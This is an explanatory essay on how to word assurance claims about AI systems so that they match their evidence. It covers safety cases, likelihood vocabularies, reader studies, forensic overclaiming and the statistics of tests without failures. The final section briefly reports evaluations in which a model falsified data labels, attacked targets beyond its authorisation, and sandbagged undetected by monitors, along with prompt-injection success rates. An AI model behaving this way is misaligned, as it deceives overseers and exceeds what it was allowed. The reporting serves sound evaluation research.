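# Calibrated Language for Assurance Claims About AI Systems

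## What an assurance claim says and when it is calibrated

An assurance claim is a statement that a system has some property, made for other people to rely on. A chatbot company makes one when it writes that its model refuses to help with weapons. So does a supplier that gives hospitals an accuracy figure for diagnostic software, or an auditor who reports finding no serious fault in a developer's controls. Most readers cannot rerun the tests behind these claims, so they rely on the wording when deciding whether to buy the software, approve the release or ask more questions.

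A claim is calibrated when its intended reader infers neither more nor less from it than the evidence supports. An overclaim is stronger, broader or more confident than its evidence. An underclaim is so weak or so hedged that it hides what the evidence does show. Underclaims also do damage, since a hospital may turn down a good tool because the supplier's lawyers hedged every sentence about it. Claims can also be implicit. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) counts even a table of test scores as a safety claim if it leads the reader to conclude that the risk is under control.

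### Four kinds of document

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use and setting. The developer or operator writes it, and regulators and assessors use it to decide whether the system may go into service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Fields from car making to health care have since adopted it too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, though these companies usually decide for themselves whether to release a system.

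Model cards and system cards are a developer's published account of a model's or system's uses, test results, risks and limits. They normally come out with the release, so the developer has already decided to release by the time an outsider reads one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives two reasons for publishing them: they supply evidence for the developer's safety claims, and they let third parties scrutinise the testing methods. Customers, researchers and officials then decide whether to build on the model, study it further or regulate it.

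Vendor documentation is any material a seller gives a buyer, such as data sheets, instructions and sales pages. The buyer reads it to decide whether to purchase the system and what to use it for. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the international vocabulary standard for this field, describes a more formal document, the assurance case report, which suppliers can use at project decision points and acquirers can use to monitor progress.

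An auditor examines what another party has declared. The standard ISO/IEC 17029 defines a claim as information that the client declares, about one moment or a whole period, and that an outside body then checks. (The definition appears in ISS's *claim*, a glossary entry from the Serbian standards institute.) An audit report therefore involves two claims, the client's and the auditor's verdict on it. Investors, customers and regulators read the report to decide whether they can rely on the client's claim.

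### Claim, evidence and argument

ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. A full claim includes limits on the property's value and on the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits, along with how long and under what conditions the claim applies. Evidence is the data that an argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument is the explanation of why those data support the claim.

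Developers often omit the argument that connects test results to a safety claim. In mid-2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported tests for dangerous capabilities. The models often seemed to do well on these tests, especially those for biological threats and hacking, but the companies usually did not explain why such results indicated safety.

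How much argument a claim needs depends on the reader. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, use the example of software that predicts when an intensive care patient can come off a ventilator. One developer might tell another that the system is safe to deploy because it scored 0.94 on AUC-ROC, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. That may be enough for the other developer, but a clinician would also need to know what the score measures and how it relates to safe operation.

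### Five things a claim can get wrong

In an invented example, a company's own staff draw 1,000 harmful requests at random from logged English-language attempts and send them to version 4.1 of its assistant, with the filter on. The assistant refuses all of them. The company then writes, "Our assistant is safe against misuse."

This is a respectable test, and random sampling makes it better than one that uses hand-picked examples. The sentence still goes well beyond the test result.

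| What the staff tested | What the sentence covers |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the assistant refused | Whether it is safe against misuse |
| Version 4.1 | Any version |
| The filter on | Any setting |
| Requests in English | Any language |
| Kinds of attempt already in the log | Any kind, including ones nobody has tried yet |
| 1,000 requests on particular dates | Every request, with no end date |

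The top row concerns the property. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) calls something directly measurable a criterion and something abstract, such as intelligence, a construct. It warns that companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then announce broad abilities such as reasoning, sometimes without meaning to overstate. The assistant company does the same when it infers safety, which staff cannot count, from refusals, which they can. It would need an argument that misuse comes as recognisably harmful requests, since a patient user might get what they want through a series of questions that each look innocent.

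The remaining rows are mostly about scope, meaning the system version, settings, users, uses and dates to which a claim applies. A writer can easily include scope, as in the sample claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents within approved enterprise environments. Another sample claim in the paper is that the system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks and consistency metrics, which does not establish whether the previous version was acceptably safe.

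Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true. It is easy to confuse with a probability inside the claim. "The filter stops 99 per cent of harmful requests" contains a probability but doesn't state how confident the company is in that figure. The invented company's plain "is" expresses no doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that some doubt remains even in a good safety case. Some certainly remains after 1,000 refusals, and how much can be calculated.

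The company also names no evidence. From its sentence alone a reader cannot tell 1,000 random requests from ten chosen ones, or from none.

The reader also can't tell who vouches for the result. "Our" identifies the company as the speaker but doesn't show that its own staff ran the test. A sensible reader would give an outside tester's result different weight, even if the finding were the same. Using outside testers doesn't automatically fix this. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access to the model they had.

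### Calibration without a track record

In forecasting, calibration describes a long record of predictions. A forecaster is calibrated at the 70 per cent level if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A claim about version 4.1 of an assistant has no such record, because the company makes it once, about one system, and may replace the system before anyone learns how often it failed.

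A definition of calibration for a single claim has to compare the claim directly with its evidence. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes one for scientific findings, and it carries over fairly well to assurance claims. Li breaks a claim into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary (where it applies) and a modal status (such as possible, supported or demonstrated). Each claim *C* requires a level of support, Req(*C*). The evidence *E* provides a level of support, Sup(*E*, *C*), which depends partly on how independent and reliable the evaluator is. The evidence licenses the claim if Sup(*E*, *C*) is at least as great as Req(*C*). If it falls short, the difference is the claim-evidence gap.

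Being licensed in this sense is different from being true. If the assistant is in fact safe against misuse, the company's sentence is true but still an overclaim. If better evidence later shows a licensed claim to be false, the company should withdraw it, but it did nothing wrong by making it.

Calibration in Li's sense also rules out claims that are too weak. A calibrated claim must be among the strongest that the evidence justifies, so "the assistant may refuse some harmful requests" fails too, because the test showed much more than that. There can be several strongest claims, since some claims can't be ranked against each other. For example, a claim that sets a very low limit on the failure rate but covers only English is neither stronger nor weaker than one that sets a higher limit but covers ten languages.

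The notation should not create an impression of precision. Li describes the scheme as schematic, and each field has to settle for itself what a given claim requires. There is no agreed value of Req for "safe against misuse", for example. The scheme does let a writer adjust the parts of a claim separately, such as by narrowing the boundary and leaving the strength alone, instead of just adding "may".

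### True sentences that mislead

Suppose the company drops its slogan and writes "our assistant refused all 1,000 harmful requests in our test." The statement is true, but many readers will assume that the requests covered the main languages and the known tricks, because they expect a company to mention it if they didn't. Li accounts for this by separating the literal claim from the implied one, which a title, a chart or a press release can inflate. The evidence may support the literal claim without supporting the implied one.

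Kaas and Habli reach the same problem by arguing that a safety claim is descriptive. Somebody first makes a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and whether the system meets that bar is then a factual matter. With a lift, it is a factual matter whether the cables are a hundred times stronger than the load requires, and a separate question whether they ought to be a thousand times stronger. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, since people's values affect how they read the evidence. But the distinction shows another problem with "safe against misuse", because the company never stated a bar.

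They also hold that a claim backed by a proper safety case is a claim to knowledge, more than a report of what the developer believes. To count as knowledge, the belief must be true and come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Random sampling from a log is a reliable way to learn about requests like those in the log, but a poor way to learn about misuse in general.

This knowledge is always fallible, partly because safety cases use informal arguments, whose conclusions are likely but never certain. AI adds further reasons for doubt. A system may learn something other than what its developers intended, its inner workings are opaque even to them, and its setting may change. For example, a ventilator system that learned from patients in a London hospital might misjudge patients in Tokyo. ISO/IEC/IEEE set a stricter-looking standard, which requires an assurance case to offer a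 sound argument. Such an argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion cannot be false. Since no developer can be certain that every premise about a neural network's behaviour is true, Kaas and Habli's version seems closer to what a safety case can deliver.

So how should a developer communicate something it knows only fallibly? Kaas and Habli turn to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation generally presume each other to be cooperative. He set out four groups of rules, or maxims:

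- Quality: do not assert what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Because listeners assume that a speaker follows these rules, they infer things the speaker never stated. Grice called this implicature. In his best-known example, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising his command of English and his regular attendance. Both remarks may be true, but the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. *Implicating* (Bianchi, 2013) quotes Grice's comment about another case, that a sentence's "truth might be very boring and its misleadingness very important".

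The maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that a speaker may have to choose between giving less information than the listener wants, which breaks Quantity, and asserting something without enough evidence, which breaks Quality. An assurance claim can therefore be miscalibrated in two ways, as an underclaim that breaks Quantity or an overclaim that breaks Quality.

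Kaas and Habli use the maxims to judge imagined exchanges about the ventilator system. In one, the developer gives well-calibrated answers. A regulator asks why the system takes ethnicity, gender and age as inputs. The developer replies that they were in the training data, the team left them in, and analysis found their importance to be near zero. When the regulator asks whether a version without those inputs behaves differently, the developer admits that nobody has trained one.

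In Kaas and Habli's example, a patient asks how anyone can be sure that the system will predict correctly. The clinician mentions that there are always risks, explains that the machine only assists, and ends by expressing confidence that it will predict correctly for this patient. Kaas and Habli find the answer sufficient, but it looks more like an overclaim, since it offers no error rate and ends in a personal assurance. They rate an exchange by how efficiently it persuades the listener of a claim that they assume to be true, but a patient, buyer or regulator is in no position to assume that.

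Grice's theory has a more general weakness: speaker and listener may want different things. A vendor, for example, wants to make the sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a defendant who, asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He is exploiting the jury's presumption that he is being cooperative. The theory is also bad at predicting which inference people will draw. "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all do, but it does not suggest that fewer than several do, although the maxims seem to support both conclusions equally. A developer therefore cannot work out from the maxims alone what its readers will infer from a sentence, and would have to ask them.

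An honest writer can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as in "some athletes smoke; indeed, all do." Li similarly recommends pairing each claim with the stronger claim that the evidence does not support.

### A tidy document and a well-supported one

A company can name the version, the filter, the language and the tester, and still have weak evidence. Samadi's scoring scheme for public safety documents assesses documentation and evidence separately. A reviewer scores a claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, including scope, threat model, capability evidence and monitoring. Safeguards and the risk that remains after them carry the most weight, 18 points of 100. The total measures how well the document supports the claim. The reviewer separately rates confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. High confidence requires public methods and meaningful outside challenge or replication.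 If the invented company published every detail of its test, it could score well on documentation, but confidence in its evidence would be medium at best because only its own staff have run the test.

The reverse also happens. A serious evaluation becomes weak public evidence when the company compresses it into a line that hides its uncertainty.

Feakins and colleagues describe what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They worry that safety cases for frontier AI could drift that way, because these tend to argue that a system is safe to release since its developers found no problems in testing. They point out that aircraft engineers rely on careful decisions throughout design and development, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough. By that standard, the 1,000 refusals amount only to a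 good test flight. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, who have to rely more on tests because they understand far less than aircraft engineers about why their systems behave as they do. But this limited understanding is also a reason for developers to claim less from a single test.

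## Words for likelihood and how readers understand them

A developer that decides to claim less usually adds a hedging word, so "the model is safe" becomes "the model is unlikely to cause harm". Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have spent decades trying to give such words fixed meanings. Psychologists have found that readers often don't pick up those meanings, though printing numbers next to the words helps.

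### Three vocabularies

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who worked on these estimates, how likely an attack the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

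*Words of Estimative Probability* describes how Kent and a colleague first attached odds to eleven phrases, but found that the distinctions were sharper than the intelligence could support. They then started from the odds instead and settled on five bands. They kept "possible" off the scale, reserving it for important things to which an analyst could assign no odds, and ruled that nobody should modify it. Their rules therefore excluded "serious possibility". Kent met so much indifference and mockery that he gave up on an official vocabulary.

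According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing likelihoods as percentages in two of its main product lines. The mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons contained confidence language that its writers did not explain, according to National Intelligence University, and in 2004 Congress required reviewers to check how analysts express uncertainty. The current rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015. It requires analysts who express a likelihood to use a term from a seven-step scale.

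The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own seven-step scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The table gives all three scales as percentages.

| Level | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | almost certain, 87–99 | almost certain, 95–99 | virtually certain, 99–100 |
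| | | very likely, 80–95 | very likely, 90–100 |
| | probable, 63–87 | likely, 55–80 | likely, 66–100 |
| Middle | chances about even, 40–60 | roughly even chance, 45–55 | about as likely as not, 33–66 |
| | probably not, 20–40 | unlikely, 20–45 | unlikely, 0–33 |
| | | very unlikely, 5–20 | very unlikely, 0–10 |
| Lowest | almost certainly not, 2–12 | almost no chance, 1–5 | exceptionally unlikely, 0–1 |

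A 40 per cent risk is "unlikely" under ICD 203 and "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. Kent accepted "virtually certain" as a synonym for "almost certain", which he centred on 93 per cent, while the IPCC reserves it for 99 per cent and above. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so something 99.9 per cent certain also counts as "likely". Kent's own usage was inconsistent. He accepted "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which his chart centres on 30 per cent, but a note to readers beside the chart puts "unlikely" at about 25. If a system card calls a risk "unlikely" without naming a scale, readers can't tell which of these meanings is intended.

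### Likelihood is separate from confidence

Someone who has never tested a model against a new kind of attack might say its chance of holding up is "fifty-fifty" and mean only "I don't know". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

The IPCC rates the strength of the support on another scale, called confidence, which has five steps from very low to very high. Authors set it by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the level of agreement across the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). The guidance says not to read confidence as a probability, though some safety engineers attach numbers to confidence in an argument.

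The scale authors can use depends on how much they know. If they can work out a probability, and their confidence is high or very high, they state the likelihood and may leave out the confidence level. If they know only the direction of an effect, they give a confidence level where they can. If they barely understand the process, they describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as fact.

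ODNI's directive also separates confidence from likelihood, and forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. Someone who reads "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may blend the two into one vague impression of safety. Under the directive, accuracy also requires that the customer receive the message the analyst intended to send, which is close to the definition of a calibrated claim.

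### What readers make of the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois understood the IPCC's words for likelihood. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them altered. For each sentence, they estimated the probability it was meant to convey and gave the lowest and highest plausible values. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could click to open the IPCC's conversion table. A third saw the official numerical range next to the word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

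When the text gave no numbers, 53 per cent of readers' best estimates fell outside the official range, and these erred towards the middle of the scale. "Very likely" officially means above 90 per cent, but readers' median estimate was 86 per cent, and a quarter of readers put it below 70 per cent. "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" had the same median estimate, 33 per cent. The clickable table made little difference. For the four main terms, 6 per cent of readers' ranges lay wholly within the official range without the table, compared with 13.5 per cent with it.

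Printing numbers in the sentence helped, cutting out-of-range estimates to 41 per cent, but the median reading of "very unlikely" was still 17 per cent, even though the printed range stopped at 10 per cent. The wording of the sentences may explain some of this. To get enough examples of the negative terms, the researchers had reversed some statements, so that one said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. A reader who loses track of the double negative will answer with a high number. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and double negatives can't explain the results for "very likely".

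Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and the main finding held up (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) counts almost 11,000 valid responses and reports that people in every sample read the statements as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers' were.

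Numbers also help readers understand statements of likelihood in intelligence reports. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people on the terms that NATO uses. Readers' interpretations matched the official meanings significantly better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw the words alone.

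Budescu thinks the IPCC also chose the wrong probability ranges for its likelihood words. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from how Americans use the words in daily life, then checked them against British and Australian readings. About 40 per cent of readings fit the new ranges, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's. Better definitions therefore help, but most readings still fell outside the new ranges.

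Because readers interpret likelihood words as closer to the middle of the scale, assurance claims tend to sound weaker than the evidence supports. If a developer has strong evidence that a failure is very unlikely and says so, readers may still think the chance is one in five or higher. These experiments don't show whether people read a vendor's hedges the same way they read a climate panel's.

### The case for words

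Despite these results, people still use words, partly because they find them more natural and partly because exact figures can suggest precision that nobody has. Budescu and colleagues say the IPCC chose words partly because some of the events it describes are ambiguous and the sources of doubt are hard to measure. A vague term also lets authors who disagree accept the same sentence. An article on intelligence reform in The Cipher Brief calls the ICD 203 scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and points out that much of the best analysis happens in a quick email or phone call.

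Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that a writer on uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. Kent conceded only that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it.

The objection that numbers imply false precision applies to "73 per cent" but not to a range. Budescu and colleagues suggest keeping the word and adjusting the range to the evidence, so that one finding is "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". Readers in their experiment noticed the width of the range and gave narrower ranges themselves when shown narrower ones. The researchers suspect that when a report uses a vague word to cover disagreement among its authors, readers often disagree more about the word than the authors did about the fact.

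A better argument for words is that some doubt cannot be quantified. An invented range would then be worse than none, and the IPCC's evidence terms or Kent's bare "possible" work well. Getting customers to accept such terms is difficult. Kent complained that policymakers would not accept "impossible to estimate", so his office sometimes supplied figures labelled as planning assumptions. It once overprinted tables of such figures in red in case somebody separated them from the warnings.

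A company that has measured how often its filter catches harmful requests should report that figure instead of writing only that the filter is "very likely" to catch one.

### Hair comparison in court

Forensic examiners faced a harder problem because they had neither reliable probabilities nor agreed terms for likelihood. An examiner who compares hairs under a microscope can say that a defendant's hair resembles one from the crime scene. The defendant is then one of an unknown number of people the crime-scene hair might have come from.

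In April 2015 the FBI published early results from a review of its examiners' past testimony, conducted with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The reviewers read 268 trial transcripts in which an examiner's testimony counted against the defendant. In 257 of them, or 96 per cent, the examiner had made statements that went beyond the science. These included 33 of the 35 cases that ended in a death sentence. An overstated match does not show that the defendant was innocent, since there may have been other evidence.

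The reviewers looked for three errors. Some examiners said or implied that the hair could only have come from one person. Some put a probability on the match without data to support it. Others cited the number of hairs they had examined in their careers, as if that showed how often they were right. The second error is a reason not to conclude from the experiments above that writers should always give numbers. An unsupported number probably misleads a jury more than a vague word would.

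Starting in 2018, the Justice Department issued rules on wording for its forensic examiners, one field at a time. Examiners may not call a method infallible, claim that it has a "zero error rate", or cite the number of examinations they have performed as a direct measure of accuracy. The rules remove the worst overclaims, but banning phrases doesn't show the jury how strong the evidence is. A fingerprint examiner may still report a "source identification", a verbal category with no number attached.

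### Three phrases that mislead

"Unlikely" draws readers' attention to why an outcome might not happen, even when they take it to mean about the same probability as a more positive phrase. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 people in Britain read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Both groups put the probability near 20 per cent. But when asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 97 per cent of the "unlikely" group chose one for the outcome not happening, against 20 per cent of the other group. The "unlikely" group was also more likely to think that the scientist using the phrase was disagreeing with colleagues (48 per cent against 22). In another experiment, "10–33%" worked much like "a small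 probability", directing attention to the chance that the event would happen.

Kent noted in a footnote that a 30 per cent chance of something important matters a great deal, yet calling it "unlikely" sounds dismissive. The same problem arises when a developer writes that a model is "unlikely" to help someone build a weapon.

**"No evidence of"** can mean that people searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that nobody searched. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous ability, and its test for that ability never gives a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability 95 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the test would detect it half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 11 per cent. If the company runs no test, the chance stays at 20 per cent. (For a starting chance *p* and a detection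 rate *d*, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).) "We have no evidence of this ability" is true in all three cases, so the reader also needs the detection rate, or at least a description of the search.

**"Cannot rule out"** literally means only that the probability is above zero. Kent's example is a race with ten horses, any of which might win, "even the one with three legs". But people rarely mention such remote possibilities, so a reader reasonably infers that the danger is serious. The strongest statement the hair examiners could defend, that the defendant could not be excluded, has the same weakness, since a juror may hear it as a match.

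Writers can properly use "cannot rule out" the way Kent used "possible", to flag something serious to which they can't assign odds, so that readers make contingency plans. AI developers use it this way to explain precautions. Kent warned that this stops working if writers also use the term for trivial possibilities. Readers also can't tell from the phrase why the writer can't rule something out. The tests may have produced worrying results, or they may have been too weak to settle the matter, and a reader would respond differently to each.

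### Language models as writers and readers

Language models now draft and summarise many of these documents, and they handle hedges unreliably. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-5 rated such sentences, it was typically about 14 points away from the human average, while a small model trained on human ratings was within about 7. The study kept only about a quarter of its 50,000 human ratings, discarding those too far from the average, so it probably overstates how much people agree. It also found that most models, when answering factual questions, chose hedges that matched their accuracy poorly, though careful prompting helped.

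A model might still use "probably" consistently in its own way, so that a user could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's own confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers contradicted each other. A given hedge predicted that confidence fairly well within one set of questions but less well across different sets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so what a user learns about its "probably" from trivia questions may not apply to other material.

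*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models turn known probabilities into words. The models were given simulated predictions and asked to choose from the IPCC's seven likelihood terms, and from a second list describing how certain the prediction was. They generally chose the same words when asked again, but often put them in the wrong order, for example by using a stronger word for a lower probability. They did substantially worse on certainty than on likelihood, and supplying the summary figures did not fix the problem. Most of the models were small, and companies have since released stronger ones. But the scoring was lenient in one respect. It checked only whether stronger words went with higher numbers and whether the model used enough of the words, so a model that called every 60 per cent chance "very likely" could still have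 scored well.

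## What a test without failures supports

The assistant that refused all 1,000 harmful requests in the test may still comply with some in use, but the result puts an upper limit on how often.

Suppose each request, drawn at random and independently from the same log, has a chance *p* of getting past the assistant. The chance of *n* refusals in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

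(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the "rule of three".

For 1,000 requests the limit is 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true rate may be much lower, but this test can't show that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a failure that a test this size could miss. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave the model a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would find no failures almost one time in five.

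Statisticians call 0.3 per cent an upper limit at "95 per cent confidence" because, if the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. How confident someone is that the rate is below 0.3 per cent also depends on what they believed before the test. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would end up with almost the same limit.

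### How many trials a claim needs

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed if none fail | Trials needed if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

One vendor has claimed an error rate below one in 100,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the number of error-free trials needed to support that claim at exactly 299,572. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so an error-free run on it supports only a claim that the error rate is below about one in 700.

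The last column comes from adding the chance of exactly one failure to the equation, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives a limit of roughly 4.7/*n*. If one of the 1,000 requests had succeeded, the limit would have risen from 0.3 to 0.47 per cent. This change is fairly small, but the failure would have proved that the assistant can fail in this way.

Showing that a new version is safer than the old one is harder still. Suppose the old version fails on 0.1 per cent of requests and the developer hopes to have halved that rate. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 prompts without a failure is 0.77 times as likely if the rate is unchanged as if it has halved. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the test should still put the chance of no improvement at about 43 per cent.

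### "We found no failures" and "failures are rare"

OpenAI tested whether Astra would go beyond its assigned task by giving it extremely hard hacking puzzles with an easier, forbidden route to an answer. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases", against 48 per cent for its predecessor. In the system card, OpenAI adds that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", because the test used only two planted targets.

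The caution was justified. The same card describes simulated hacking challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A tester who did only 100 runs, all with the stricter instructions, would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no attacks.

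"We found no failures" describes only a test, so a claim that failures are rare in use also needs a number of trials and a reason to think that use will resemble the test. OpenAI has better support for such a claim from replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, during which its monitor raised no flag at the highest severity. If the tasks count as independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of these flags is about one in 18,000 tasks. That limit applies to flags on OpenAI's internal coding work, and an outside customer's work may be different.

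Researchers can sometimes estimate how often a rare failure occurs without running hundreds of thousands of trials. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after the training. These results didn't establish that the failure rate was zero, and they couldn't show whether the training had helped.

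One method for estimating the rate of a rare failure mathematically reverses the change that training made to the model's word choices until the failure becomes common. It then measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back. In 37 of 41 cases the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement, and checking about 1,000 outputs was enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. But the method needs full access to the model from both before and after training, and it covers only failures that someone has already defined.

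### Where AI tests break the formula's assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, are drawn from the kind of use the claim covers, and are run on the same system. It also assumes that the test would expose a failure if the system were prone to it.

Test prompts are often unlike real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some difference is expected, because most of the real queries were ordinary and attacks should look different from them. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a better comparison. Without an argument that links the test to real use, a test without failures puts no upper limit on failures in use, because those failures may all involve requests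 that the test didn't cover. Tests can also overstate failure rates. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so failure rates on those tests are higher than in normal traffic.

Attackers don't choose requests at random either. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, even an attacker who learned nothing from failed attempts would have an even chance of success after 231 independent tries. Real attackers also adapt. When the security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in outside content, it estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time. Kaur argues that a hundred probes count as one trial if the tester adjusts each in light of the last. On that count, a thousand probes in ten such campaigns give an *n* of 10 and a limit of 26 per cent.

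Related prompts cause a similar problem. If a test has groups of *m* similar prompts and the results within a group have correlation *ρ*, a standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If the 1,000 requests had been 25 variants of each of 40 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 294 independent requests, and the limit would rise from 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Kaur treats the correction as approximate, but the limit certainly rises. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that for a sufficiently cautious assessor, further failure-free runs can eventually reduce confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions in which doubts about independence hardly matter.

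Running each prompt only a few times can also miss failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7 per cent of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples. For any one of those pairs, three samples without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent.

A result also describes only the version tested. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that even a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

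Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that the model has. Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and reporting how often it shows up. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result, so readers don't know the detection rate they need to interpret a test without failures. A good procedure can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If it produces harm 90 per cent of the time with an unsafe model and 10 per cent with an acceptable one, a single attempt that finds nothing shifts the odds towards safety ninefold. A fixed set of prompts might need about 4,400 trials without a failure to do the same. The model may also deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when told to, without its monitors detecting it.

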